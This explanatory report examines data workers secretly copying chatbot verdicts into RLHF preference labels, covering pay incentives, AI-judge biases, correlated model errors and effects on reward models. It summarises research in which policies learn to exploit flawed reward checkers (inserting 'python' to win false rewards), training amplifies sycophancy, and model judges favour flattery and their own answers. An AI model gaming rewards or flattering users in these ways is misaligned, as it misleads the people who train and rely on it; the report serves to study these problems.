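Time limits give workers a more direct reason to use AI. More than half of the respondents who had an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Also, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had inadequate training. A chatbot can speed up the work and supply answers the worker does not know. The survey comes from organisations that campaign for better conditions, and dissatisfied workers may have been more likely to take part, so its percentages may not hold for all American data workers.

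In October 2026 the Turkish news site Bianet described a communications specialist, under the name Victoria, who worked on a project for a leading AI lab. The client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and workers were not paid for tasks that ran over. The workforce also tripled, and new tasks disappeared within seconds. Victoria had been billing 20 hours a week, but she billed three hours in total over her last two weeks.

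Workers may not know what standard they have to meet. One worker recalled in the New Zealand magazine The Spinoff that a manager told them the quality of their work was high but their speed counted against them. They were not supposed to use all the available time, and they never found out how the company measured speed or what to aim for. On Victoria's project, team leaders rarely answered questions about changing guidelines, and workers feared that one bad rating could end their contract.

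Some of the preparation may also be unpaid. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* found British job advertisements for Outlier that offered less than the minimum wage of £12.21 an hour and said pay could be even lower, or zero, during onboarding. A worker who has spent unpaid hours learning a project has a reason to make up the lost pay quickly once paid tasks arrive.

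Stable projects can end abruptly too. Deniz, another of Bianet's sources, worked in a team of 30 for the Russian technology company Yandex, which pays specialists much less than Mercor does but has a reputation for stability. After two years, the whole team received an email saying the project was over.

Low pay cannot be the whole explanation. Project Lily pays more than $50 an hour, according to a reviewer in North America cited by The Insider, yet Mercor, which organises the work, still removes people for using AI. High pay does not guarantee security. For *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours*, Bitter (2026) spoke to four people who trained AI for Uber's clients. They earned more per hour than in similar jobs but described chaotic schedules, and Uber had recently let two of them go.

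### A worked example

Suppose, for example, a task pays $5 and takes 20 minutes by hand or 5 minutes with a model. In an hour, an honest worker completes three tasks and earns $15, while a worker who uses the model completes 12 and earns $60. Cheating therefore earns an extra $45 an hour, or $3.75 for each of the 12 tasks.

Suppose also that the supplier dismisses anyone it catches, and that dismissal costs the worker $600 in future work. If p is the chance of detection on each task, cheating stops paying when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

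p × $600 ≥ $3.75

The break-even value of p is 3.75/600, or about 0.6%. At that rate, a worker could expect to cheat on 160 tasks before the supplier noticed. Those tasks would take a little over 13 hours and earn the worker an extra $600, the same amount they would lose when caught.

If the project is about to end and only $60 of work remains, the break-even rate rises to about 6%. The supplier would have to catch cheating ten times as often to deter it, just when it may have the least interest in checking. For a worker with a secure year of work at the American survey's median earnings of $22,620, a detection rate of about one task in 6,000 would be enough.

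This calculation assumes piecework and an unlimited supply of tasks. A worker on an hourly rate earns nothing extra by finishing early unless they keep the clock running. They may still use AI to save effort or meet a time limit. If the platform offers only three tasks an hour, using a model saves the worker 45 minutes an hour but doesn't raise their pay. If a supplier refuses to pay for tasks that take longer than 15 minutes, someone who needs 20 minutes to do the task properly earns nothing by hand, so the threat of losing that work does little to deter them from using AI.

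The calculation also leaves out Carol's motive, the fear of making a mistake. If errors lead to dismissal on 1% of tasks done by hand but only 0.2% of tasks done with a model, then with $600 at stake, using the model saves an average of $4.80 per task. Adding this to the $3.75 gained by working faster raises the break-even detection rate from about 0.6% to 1.4%. Wrongful accusations also weaken the deterrent, because a worker who may lose the job anyway has less to gain from following the rules.

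Most importantly, the example treats everyone as willing to cheat when it pays. Some people will not, because they promised to do the work themselves or think that it needs a person. In 2023, after researchers claimed that ChatGPT labelled tweets better than crowd workers, Turkopticon, an organisation of Mechanical Turk workers, responded with *Beware the Hype*. The workers argued that a person still has to decide whether a text is good, and that computers lack access to changing norms of respectful speech. They were objecting to requesters who might replace them, but their argument also applies to colleagues who use chatbots.

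### Pay and contract length as remedies

Alice demands better contracts, with higher pay and longer-lasting work, but in the example only the longer-lasting work lowers the break-even detection rate. Doubling the piece rate to $10 doubles both the gain from cheating, to $7.50 per task, and the value of the lost future work, to $1,200, so the break-even rate stays at about 0.6%. Doubling the amount of future work at the old piece rate halves the break-even rate to about 0.3%.

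Higher pay helps deter cheating if it makes the job better than the worker's alternatives. The $600 is 40 hours of honest work at $15 an hour. If the worker could immediately earn $12 an hour elsewhere, dismissal would cost only $120, and the break-even detection rate would be about 3%. If the job paid $30 an hour, dismissal would cost $720 and the rate would fall to about 1%, even though each cheated task would bring in twice as much. The alternative may be worth much less than $12 an hour for journalists who told Nieman Lab that they had turned to Outlier as staff jobs and freelance assignments became scarce.

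Longer contracts deter AI use only if workers believe the contracts will last. Someone who has seen a two-year project end by email has reason to doubt a supplier's promise of future work, and so to act as if they had less to lose. Giving notice before a project ends is fairer, but it also lets workers know when they have little left to lose. A supplier could offset this with a completion bonus that workers forfeit if the supplier confirms they used AI. In the example, a $540 bonus on top of the last $60 of work would bring the break-even rate back to 0.6%. A falsely accused worker would lose the bonus too, so the supplier would need better evidence than fast work and frequent em dashes.

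## How a model's judgements differ from people's in a preference dataset

A label copied from a chatbot records the chatbot's preference, and any mistake in it may recur in the labels of everyone else who used that chatbot. The evidence for both points comes from studies of AI judges, which are language models that researchers openly ask to compare or grade answers. A rater who pastes the same material into the same model should get similar results, but these studies did not examine secretly copied labels.

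### Answer order

Some AI judges tend to choose whichever answer comes first, or last. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, a public set of chatbot answers with expert verdicts. They showed each pair in both orders and measured how often the answer shown first won. That rate differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but by 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B.

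Larger and newer models generally did better, but there were exceptions. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, had a gap of 8.3 points, compared with 4.5 for GPT-4o, released in 2024. Norman and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so a chatbot that reasons before answering may behave differently.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no order bias in five models when the two answers were identical, but those models could declare a tie, which HelpSteer3-Preference's scale does not allow. Order bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons of summaries in which order affected the model's verdict. Each pair was shown in both orders, and the model chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of these comparisons and whichever came first both times in only one.

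Asking the same judge again does not reveal order bias. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B had the largest order bias and also the most repeatable verdicts. If a project shows every rater the answers in the same order, raters who paste them into such a judge will all make the same mistake. Shuffling the order for each rater would make some of these mistakes show up as disagreement between raters.

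### Length, formatting and flattery

Norman and colleagues found almost no link between an answer's length and the verdict, with a correlation below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They think length bias has fallen substantially since 2023, but warn that they used only one set of instructions.

Soumik padded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length and paired each with its original. An unbiased judge should have called every pair a tie. The bias score, which is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly favoured brevity. Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation in the MT-Bench study was only 0.0025. The padded pairs isolate the effect of length better, because MT-Bench answers also differ in content, but there were few of them.

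Formatting had a larger effect. Soumik compared plain prose with the same content in Markdown, a simple code for headings, bold text and lists. On the same kind of scale, the preference for Markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, but only +0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few to show what people in general prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that human majorities usually preferred lists to prose, much as the reward models in the study did.

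Bharadwaj and colleagues found a clearer difference over flattery. They wrote 100 questions that each expressed an opinion, for example about whether modern art is lazy, and had GPT-4o write two answers to each, one more flattering than the other. Three AI judges chose the more flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Labels copied from a model with this tendency would work against OpenAI's Project Lily, which aims partly to make ChatGPT less flattering.

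The judges in the formatting and flattery tests date from 2024 and 2025, so it is unclear whether newer models have the same preferences.

### A judge's own answers

AI judges also tend to favour answers that they or closely related models wrote, and recent models still do. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. To separate favouritism from quality, the team compared how a model ranked its own answer with how the other seven ranked it. If the other models ranked an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it second, the bias is two places.

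All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing who wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, which suggests that the models respond to the text rather than the label. Longer answers also ranked higher, by 1.31 places for each doubling in length, although longer medical answers may have been more complete. Doctors had not finished their own review, so the results show where AI judges differ from one another, but not which are closest to expert opinion.

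Some apparent self-preference comes from judges that fail to identify the right answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares judges with others of similar ability. On a set of mathematics problems, this comparison removed almost all the measured self-preference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers. Ansari and colleagues did not match judges by ability, so part of the 1.22-place effect they found may have the same explanation.

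*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that model judges mark wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake. A chatbot that a rater asks to compare its own answer with another model's may therefore overlook its own mistake, or it may favour its own style. In either case the rater may submit a biased label, which matters more to the requester than the cause.

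### People and models on the same data

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, relabelled 720 items from a public Anthropic RLHF dataset, each containing a conversation and two possible replies. They recruited 33 computer science students, and two students labelled each item in two formats. In one, the students rated each reply separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both replies, chose the better one or neither, and said how large the difference was.

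The students agreed with one another about equally well in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. But a student's choice in the comparison matched the choice implied by their separate ratings only 60% of the time. The items that caused sharp disagreement in each format overlapped by only about 25%. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends mainly on how researchers ask the question and who answers it, and that few items are ambiguous in themselves.

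They then labelled the items with eight models of at most 8 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated how predictable each reply was and treated the more predictable one as the model's preference. The models agreed with each other much more than the students did, with a kappa above 0.8 for every pair compared except one, which had 0.75. Yet the models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. The items that split the models were also almost entirely different from those that split the students, with an overlap below 7%.

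When the researchers instead asked four of the models directly for the kind of verdict a rater gives, the correlation with the human labels was lower. It was only 0.2 to 0.25 for three of the models, and the smallest model's verdicts showed no correlation.

These models are far weaker than the chatbots raters can use now, and some of the high agreement came from comparing a model with a further-trained version of itself. Agreement with people also rose with model size in the predictability test. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that AI judges still agree with one another more than with human labels, even when the researchers use each vendor's higher-tier models. If several raters copy such models, they can agree on a pair that would have divided people.

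### Shared errors and majority votes

Suppose three people label a pair that has one right answer. Each is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake does not make another's more likely. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.422 + 0.422 = 84.4%

Any two of them agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time.

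Suppose three raters each choose between two responses, and two of them copy the same model. The model is right 80% of the time, the third rater is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. The two copied answers always form the majority, so the majority is right 80% of the time. They agree with each other 100% of the time, and each agrees with the third rater's answer 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of the time. Average pairwise agreement is (100 + 65 + 65)/3, or about 77%.

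With two copies among the three raters, average accuracy rises from 75% to 78.3% and agreement rises by 14 points, yet the majority is wrong more often. Unanimous mistakes also become more common, rising from 1.6% of pairs with three independent people to 5% with two copies. High agreement can therefore hide substitution, and a requester who used it to measure quality would rate the group with copies above the independent group.

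The example assumes that all pairs are equally difficult and that both copiers get the same verdict from the model. Raters who use different chatbots would not always match, but their errors may still overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 comparisons from RewardBench. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 1 would mean that they always err together. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

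effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.56, the votes of three judges contain as much evidence as about 1.4 independent votes (3/2.12). The formula does not measure how often the majority will be right.

In the voting example, suppose the two raters use different models, each right 80% of the time. If the models' errors were independent, the majority would be right 88% of the time, better than three people. If the errors had a correlation of 0.56, the majority would be right 83.5% of the time, slightly worse than three people.

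Judges in larger panels also make correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the effective number of independent votes in a panel of nine at 2.18. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Wrong reference labels could explain part of these correlations. When a label is wrong, every judge that picks the right answer appears to be wrong. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and each judge independently misjudges 4% of pairs. Measured accuracy would be about 92%, as in Hossain and colleagues' test, and the apparent error correlation would be 0.46 even though the judges' real mistakes were uncorrelated.

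When models disagree with human labels in the same way, it matters for preference data even if nobody can say who is right. On 300 comparisons from the PKU-SafeRLHF safety dataset, the same three models matched the reference label 71% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. Their majority vote matched it 68% of the time, so combining three leading models was no better than using one.

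### The loss of minority views

Many preference comparisons have no right answer. If 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, a representative set of labels should contain both views in those proportions. If half the raters instead submit the choice of a chatbot that always picks A, A's expected share rises to 80% and B's falls to 20%. If the chatbot always picks B, B's expected share rises to 70%, which reverses the majority.

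Even a large panel of different models can match human judgements no better than a few people would. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) compared the proportions of each label given by 32 models with those given by many people on three language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On one task, the 32 models matched the human proportions only as well as about 2.3 randomly chosen human labels per item did, and on the other two as well as about 3.4 and 3.8. They estimate that adding any number of similar models would raise these figures only to between 2.4 and 4.0.

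Each new person who labels the data is another draw from the population, so the average error keeps shrinking as the sample grows. Adding more models that lean in the same direction leaves the error unchanged. The tasks studied were not preference comparisons, but a preference dataset would lose minority views in the same way if its raters copied models with similar tastes.

### How reliable human labels are

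Human labels are a poor standard if people have no settled opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is common in RLHF, especially when the question concerns values. They searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in about 20% of cases in PRISM and about 36% in PluriHarms. One person gave the same chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions.

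The researchers classified 44 cases in PRISM in which a person had given clearly different scores to the same exchange. They attributed 25 to the person having no real opinion and 14 to opinions formed on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind.

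In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. The more inconsistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average, so their inconsistency did not cancel out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

The flips show that the choice of raters matters, but not that the remaining raters were right. The scale may also explain part of the pattern, because someone who scores nearly every prompt above 90 has little room to contradict themselves by 15 points. Strict raters can therefore look more consistent than lenient ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

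### Is a copied label worse than a careless one?

For questions with a right answer, a model's label can be better than a careless person's. The table below assumes, as in the voting example, that careful people are right 75% of the time and the model 80%, and adds careless raters who flip a coin.

| The three raters | Majority right | Average pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Three careful people | 84.4% | 62.5% |
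| Two careful people, one copying the model | 86.3% | 64.2% |
| One careful person, two copying the model | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| Two careful people, one flipping a coin | 75.0% | 54.2% |
| One careful person, two flipping coins | 62.5% | 50.0% |

In both cases, the majority label is more accurate when raters copy the model than when they choose at random. If only one rater copies, the majority label is also more accurate than if that rater had judged carefully, because the model is more accurate than a careful person and no other rater shares its errors.

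With many raters, the comparison reverses, and copying a model becomes worse than guessing. If 40 people are careful and 61 flip coins, the coin flips largely cancel out and the majority is right about 98% of the time. If the 61 copy one model instead, the majority is right 80% of the time, and adding raters does not help as long as most of them copy it. The 98% is too optimistic, because real people also share misunderstandings, as the lower harm scores of inconsistent raters suggest. Copying also raises agreement among raters, so the requester does not get the warning that low agreement gives when raters are careless.

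Research on text labelling also suggests that a few human labels can be more useful than many model labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 models and used the results to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. Using 100 human labels kept the rate of false discoveries at around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when the researchers combined human and model labels without correcting for the models' errors. However, the study treated human labels as the truth, which gives people an advantage in the comparison.

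When the question is whether a program works or a medical claim is correct, a capable model may be more accurate than a tired rater, and a requester might reasonably prefer its label. But when the question is whether a reply sounds flattering or a story is engaging, the requester is trying to measure people's reactions. A random label adds no information about those reactions, while a label copied from a model can add a consistent preference that people do not have.

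## What substituted labels do to the reward model and the trained model

A reward model fits whatever preference its training labels contain. If raters copy a share a of the labels from a chatbot, that preference is a weighted average of two sources:

observed preference = (1 − a) × people's preference + a × chatbot's preference

Suppose a dataset has many pairs in which one answer is concise and the other detailed. People choose the concise answer in 60% of these pairs, and the chatbot chooses it in 30%. If raters copy 30% of their labels from the chatbot, the dataset shows a 51% preference for the concise answer (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30%). The figure falls to 50% if they copy one third and to 48% if they copy 40%. At 48%, the reward model learns to score detailed answers higher, even though people choose the concise answer more often.

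Random labels, by contrast, shrink a preference but cannot reverse it. If coin flips replace 40% of the labels, the concise answer still gets 56% of all labels, and if they replace 90%, it gets 51%.

The error from copying equals the share of labels copied (a) times the difference between the chatbot's preference and people's. If people prefer the concise answer in 60% of pairs and the chatbot prefers it in 55%, copying 40% of the labels lowers the observed preference only to 58%. Copied labels therefore do most of their damage on traits where the chatbot and people differ.

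### Why more data does not remove the bias

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) derives the same formula for a different problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stressful work may shift raters' preferences, a hypothesis they have not yet tested. Their mathematics applies to any group of labels biased in one direction. Such a bias, like the one that similar AI judges share, does not average out as the dataset grows.

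In the example with 30% copied labels, 1,000 labels would give a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 54%. With 100,000 labels from the same source, the interval would narrow to between 50.7% and 51.3%. More labels make the estimate of the mixture more precise, but they don't bring it closer to 60%.

Adding labels from a cleaner source helps, but slowly. If 400 of a dataset's 1,000 labels are copies, the requester needs just over 200 verified human labels to bring the copied share below one third and restore the correct direction of the preference. Adding 1,000 verified labels would halve the copied share to 20% and raise the observed preference to 54%, which is still six points too low.

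### How training the policy can enlarge a small bias

Training the policy can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard result for an ideal policy trained with the usual penalty for moving away from its starting point. For two answers A and B:

new odds of A over B = starting odds × e^(d/λ)

Here d is the reward for A minus the reward for B, and λ is the strength of the penalty. A smaller λ gives a larger change.

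The table below applies this formula to the example, assuming that the starting policy gives concise and detailed answers equally often, that λ is 0.1, and that the reward depends only on whether an answer is concise.

| Share of labels replaced | Preference for concise, copied labels | Policy's concise answers | Preference for concise, coin flips | Policy's concise answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
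| 0% | 60% | 98% | 60% | 98% |
| 30% | 51% | 60% | 57% | 94% |
| 40% | 48% | 31% | 56% | 92% |

Raising the copied share from 30% to 40% changes the observed preference by only three points, but the policy's share of concise answers falls from 60% to 31%. If the substituted labels are coin flips instead, that share stays above 90%. Even with honest labels, training turns a 60% preference for concise answers into a policy that gives them 98% of the time, so it matters greatly which side of 50% the data fall on. A real policy would not follow the formula exactly, because training may stop early and rewards depend on many traits.

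*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies this kind of amplification for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. It proves that when training pressure is weak, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under strong pressure, a few answers with very high rewards can change whether it rises or falls. The effect is small if the starting policy almost never agrees with the mistake, because training then has few such answers to reinforce.

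They tested the idea on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. They then had a model generate several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and reduced it on the others.

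The sycophancy experiment supports the amplification step in the argument about copied labels, but it concerns a human bias. Shapira and colleagues say their analysis supports using feedback from explicit rules or models, which might avoid human raters' biases. Whether copied labels would help depends on the chatbot. If it flatters users more than people want, as the judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study did, copying its labels would add to the sycophancy.

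### Experiments with random errors

In most experiments on noisy preference data, researchers swap the preferred and rejected answers in randomly chosen pairs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls this a standard protocol. Swapping 20% of labels has the same average effect as replacing 40% with coin flips, because half the coin flips match the original label.

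Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trained reward models with 3 billion parameters on three public datasets after swapping 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels. They then measured accuracy on RewardBench:

| Training dataset | No added swaps | 20% swapped | 40% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 83.9% | 69.4% | 60.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.8% | 70.2% | 66.5% |
| HH-RLHF | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |

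The model trained on Skywork-Reward, a carefully selected set of 80,000 pairs, lost the most accuracy. The model trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset, lost only about two points on RewardBench, but its accuracy on other HH-RLHF comparisons fell from 68% to 60%. Substituted labels may have done less damage to HH-RLHF than to Skywork-Reward because HH-RLHF already contains many disputed labels.

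Random errors can also damage the policy. Zhang and colleagues trained one policy with a reward model that had seen no added errors, and another with a reward model trained on data with 30% of the labels swapped. The first policy had a win rate of 74.3%, and the second had 48.7%. Late in training, the second policy's answers also scored lower on a separate reward model that stood in for a human expert.

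These losses are consistent with the mixture formula. If 40% of labels are swapped, a 60% preference shrinks to 52%, which is only a fifth as far from 50%. The same response is still preferred, but a requester would need about 25 times as many labels to measure the preference equally well. With a fixed dataset, the reward model may learn chance patterns in the labels instead.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a gentler decline when labels were replaced at random. RewardBench accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% with 25% random labels, 75.7% with 50% and 53.2% when all were random. Accuracy changed little under what the paper calls systematic shifts, staying between 80.8% and 84.6%. But those shifts changed how raters used the scale, much as one person may give firmer scores than another, so they don't show what happens when a chatbot picks the opposite answer.

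### Errors that follow a pattern

Better evidence on patterned errors comes from training with automatic checkers, such as programs that mark mathematics answers right or wrong. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and concluded that whether the model being trained can learn to trigger an error usually matters more than how often the error occurs.

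In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions at random. The policy's score on a set of mathematics problems still rose from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% without reversals. Another model collapsed with only 30% reversed, so tolerance of random errors varies.

Egashira and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi also review, instead made a checker wrongly accept answers that had a particular feature. When the feature was the word "python", the policy learned to include it, and its accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the feature was opening with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When a feature earned the false reward only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

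A reward model trained on copied labels could have a similar weakness. If the chatbot favours headings and lists, the reward model may learn to favour them too, and the policy can easily produce more of them. Random labels don't consistently reward any feature, so they give the policy less to exploit. But these checkers gave simple right-or-wrong rewards, while a reward model gives graded scores based on many features. The collapse to 0.6% is a reason to worry about patterned errors, but it doesn't estimate the effect of a partly copied preference dataset.

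Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, deliberately added labels based on a combination of simple rules, such as choosing the longer answer or the one that is harder to read. On HH-RLHF, the length rule matched the original label only 52% of the time. The extra labels still improved reward models trained on small datasets, but helped less when more original labels were available. Poor labels can thus be better than none, but a rater who copies from a chatbot replaces a human label that the requester paid for.

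### The case that substitution does little harm

If a model can replace every human label without making the policy worse, it may not matter if raters secretly use one for a few labels. The strongest support for this argument comes from research on RLAIF, in which a model openly supplies the labels.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) made an early direct comparison of human and AI labels, using Google's PaLM 2 models, which are now several generations old. They trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, then used each to train a smaller model. People compared the resulting models with a baseline that had no reinforcement learning.

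| Measure | Human labels | Model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against baseline, summaries | 73% | 71% |
| Wins against baseline, helpful dialogue | 64% | 63% |
| Answers judged harmless | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons by Lee and colleagues, people chose the policy trained on model labels over the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. The differences in wins were not statistically significant. This limits how much harm replacing the human labels could have done on those tasks, since people should have preferred the policy trained on human labels if the model's labels had moved the other policy far from what they wanted. Lee and colleagues also estimated that model labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

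Some evidence even suggests that a model can correct human labels. *RLTHF* (2025) describes reversing labels that conflicted with a model's predictions, which made up 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a dataset of summaries. Policies trained on the reversed labels improved more over the starting model than policies trained on the originals. A rater who had copied a good model on those pairs might therefore have improved the data.

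A more recent comparison found a larger benefit from human work. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started from a reward model trained on existing data and tried several ways of filtering additional preference pairs. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. When the language models were shown similar examples that people had labelled, the score was 0.9 points higher than when they filtered without them.

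The human result depended heavily on how people worked. In a separate test, the same raters used three procedures on similar subsets of data. Their labels raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when they also had a description of the task and guidelines for judging it, and by 3.2 points with the full procedure, which included search engines and leading language models. Reward models trained on the three subsets before the raters labeled them differed by up to 0.6 points, so the smallest gain may not be real.

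Under the full procedure, raters could ask a language model for help but could not rely on it entirely, and had to make the final judgement themselves. The test did not separate the benefit of language models from that of search engines or stricter checking. It still gives requesters a reason to consider permitting some AI use, because banning all tools may lower the quality of honest raters' work.

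### Sending some comparisons to people and others to models

If models handle easy comparisons well, requesters can save human effort for difficult ones. *RLTHF* describes a method that prioritizes human labelling for the hard pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues' procedure tests a reward model on pairs that people have labelled, finds those it gets wrong, and looks for similar unlabelled pairs. Language models then label those, using the human examples as a guide. After eight rounds, the team used the resulting reward models to help filter tens of millions more pairs without further human work.

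Such systems give each human label more influence, so undisclosed substitution does more damage. Suppose a requester sends 10% of all comparisons to human raters, who copy their answers from a chatbot for 30% of them. Only 3% of all labels are secret copies, but they make up 30% of the human corrections. If the raters use the same model as the requester, the requester pays for human labels on the hardest cases but gets that model's labels for the copied ones.

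*RLTHF* notes that wrong labels from ordinary human mistakes tend to get mixed in with the hard cases the method sends to people, and can then spread through later rounds. Copied labels could spread in the same way.

### Why the RLAIF result may not carry over

In RLAIF, the requester controls the AI judge. Lee and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results to reduce order bias. They also tried different instructions and used those that produced the closest agreement with human labels. A rater in a hurry may paste a pair into a chatbot in only one order, with a vague question, and may switch to another chatbot halfway through the project without the requester's knowledge.

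The share of copied labels can also vary between types of prompt. Suppose people prefer concise answers 60% of the time and the chatbot prefers them 30% of the time, for both short and long prompts. If raters copy 10% of labels on short prompts and 50% on long ones, the dataset will favor concise answers 57% of the time on short prompts and 45% on long ones. The reward model would learn to favor concise answers to short prompts and detailed answers to long ones, even though neither the people's preferences nor the chatbot's depended on prompt length.

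RLAIF researchers use human judgements to check the AI judge. If raters copied some of those judgements from the same AI, the check overstates how often the judge agrees with people. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 70% of pairs. If 30% of the supposedly human labels come from the judge itself, measured agreement rises to 79% (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 100%).

Even openly suggesting labels to people can have this effect. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 raters labelled subjective material, some after seeing a model's suggestions. Raters who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident and their labels moved towards the model's. When models were tested against these labels, their F1 scores, which measure labelling accuracy from 0 to 1, rose by as much as 0.56 for some categories.

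Testing a reward model on comparisons it has not seen does not solve the problem if the same raters labelled them. In the example with 40% copied labels, a reward model that always ranks the detailed answer higher would score 52% on the test, while one that correctly reflects people's preference for concise answers would score 48%, so the requester would choose the wrong one. A small set of comparisons labelled under supervision would be more useful than a much larger set from the original raters. With 300 verified labels, a true preference of 60% would usually produce an estimate between 54% and 66%.

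The RLAIF results therefore show that model labels can work when a requester selects and tests the model, but not that an unknown mixture of model and human labels will work as well. Lee and colleagues combined human and model labels and found no improvement over human labels alone, but they knew which labels came from the model.

### Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

Some training methods try to reduce the effect of wrong labels instead of finding and removing them. One method, cDPO, changes the penalty for each label. Zhang and colleagues give this version for a reward model:

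loss = −(1 − ε) × log sigmoid(d) − ε × log sigmoid(−d)

Here d is the reward for the labelled winner minus the reward for the loser, and ε is the assumed chance that the label is reversed. With ε at 20%, training pushes the reward model towards 80% confidence in each label instead of 100%, so a single wrong label is less likely to make it give extreme scores.

A related method, rDPO, is meant to undo the average effect of random swaps. If raters flip coins for 40% of labels, which is equivalent to swapping 20%, the observed preference in the example falls from 60% to 56%. With ε set to 20%, rDPO restores it to 60%. But if raters copy 40% of labels from the chatbot, the observed preference is 48%, and rDPO moves it to about 47%, further from the true 60%. cDPO moves it to 49%, still below 50%. Both methods are designed for errors that push every preference towards 50%, so neither can restore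 one that copying has reversed.

cDPO and rDPO have limits even when errors are random. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, both methods raised average reward-model accuracy by about two points when 20% of labels were swapped, but did slightly worse than ordinary training when 40% were swapped.

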